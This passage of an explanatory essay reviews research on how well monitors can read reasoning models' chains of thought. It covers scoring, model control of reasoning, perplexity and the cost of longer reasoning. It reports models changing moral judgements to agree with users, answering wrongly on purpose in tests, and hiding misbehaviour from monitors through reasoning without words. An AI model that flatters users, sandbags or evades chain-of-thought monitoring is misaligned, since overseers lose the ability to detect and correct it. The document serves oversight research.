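OpenAI's evaluations from December 2025 gave a fairly reassuring picture. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, describe three kinds of test. Some add an influence such as a hint and check whether the monitor can detect its effect. Others ask the monitor which steps a model took, such as the theorems it used to solve a maths problem, or whether the model misbehaved. The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

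g-mean² = share of true cases flagged × share of other cases cleared

A monitor that flags 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

Most of the leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and more so when they reasoned for longer. Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability. But monitorability was very low on a test of whether a model would change its moral judgement to agree with the user. This exception matters for a commercial assistant because customers' votes might encourage it to agree with them.

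Small changes in these scores are hard to interpret. On a test that encouraged a model to answer wrongly on purpose, monitorability seemed to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had largely stopped giving deliberate wrong answers, so the monitor was checking ordinary mistakes for signs of intent. They now use 60% of the samples for each question to check whether the encouragement had a real effect, and the other 40% to score the monitor. If too few questions pass the first check, they don't report a score.

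In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether 13 models could deliberately control their chains of thought, for example by writing them entirely in lowercase or avoiding certain words. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that the models followed such instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, in a test of more than 13,000 tasks. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction, but still didn't follow it. Telling the models they were being monitored increased their control only slightly.

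A model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase would probably struggle to disguise a plan, but the two abilities aren't the same. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) tested 12 models and found that the relationship between a model's control over its reasoning and its monitorability depended on the instruction and the monitoring test. Developers therefore need to measure both control and monitorability. In OpenAI's March study, a small Olmo model's control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on maths, but later OpenAI research found that reinforcement learning can also increase control.

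That later research, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), is much less reassuring. Wang, Low and colleagues studied control along with how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning. The second ability improved as the underlying models got better at predicting text, which researchers measure with perplexity:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ ]

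where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model, so developers want to reduce it whether or not customers ever see the reasoning.

Some changes to model design also help models reason without words, and training on text written by other models can give them more control over what they write. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both measures are imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, a commercial model, already contains less incriminating evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models, according to OpenAI's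 safety report, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### Paying for reasoning that staff can monitor

Commerce also contributes to this decline in a broad sense, because companies build more capable models partly to sell them. But a laboratory that sold nothing would face the same problem if it built equally capable models in the same way. Removing the reasoning panel from a chat assistant wouldn't make its model depend more on written reasoning.

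Commercial pressure could more directly affect how long a model reasons. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. A developer that chooses the smaller model might have to accept slightly worse answers and pay for more computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Customers might also have to wait longer, although OpenAI didn't measure this.

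Customers have good reasons to resist longer reasoning, since they want quick, cheap answers and won't see most of the benefit. Companies feel this pressure, as Anthropic did when it temporarily cut Claude Code's default reasoning, and a shorter chain of thought is generally harder to monitor. A developer could limit the cost by using longer reasoning only for work where a hidden mistake or deception would do serious harm. It could also ask the model follow-up questions after a suspicious answer. This improved monitoring in OpenAI's preliminary tests, especially when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the questions as well as its replies.
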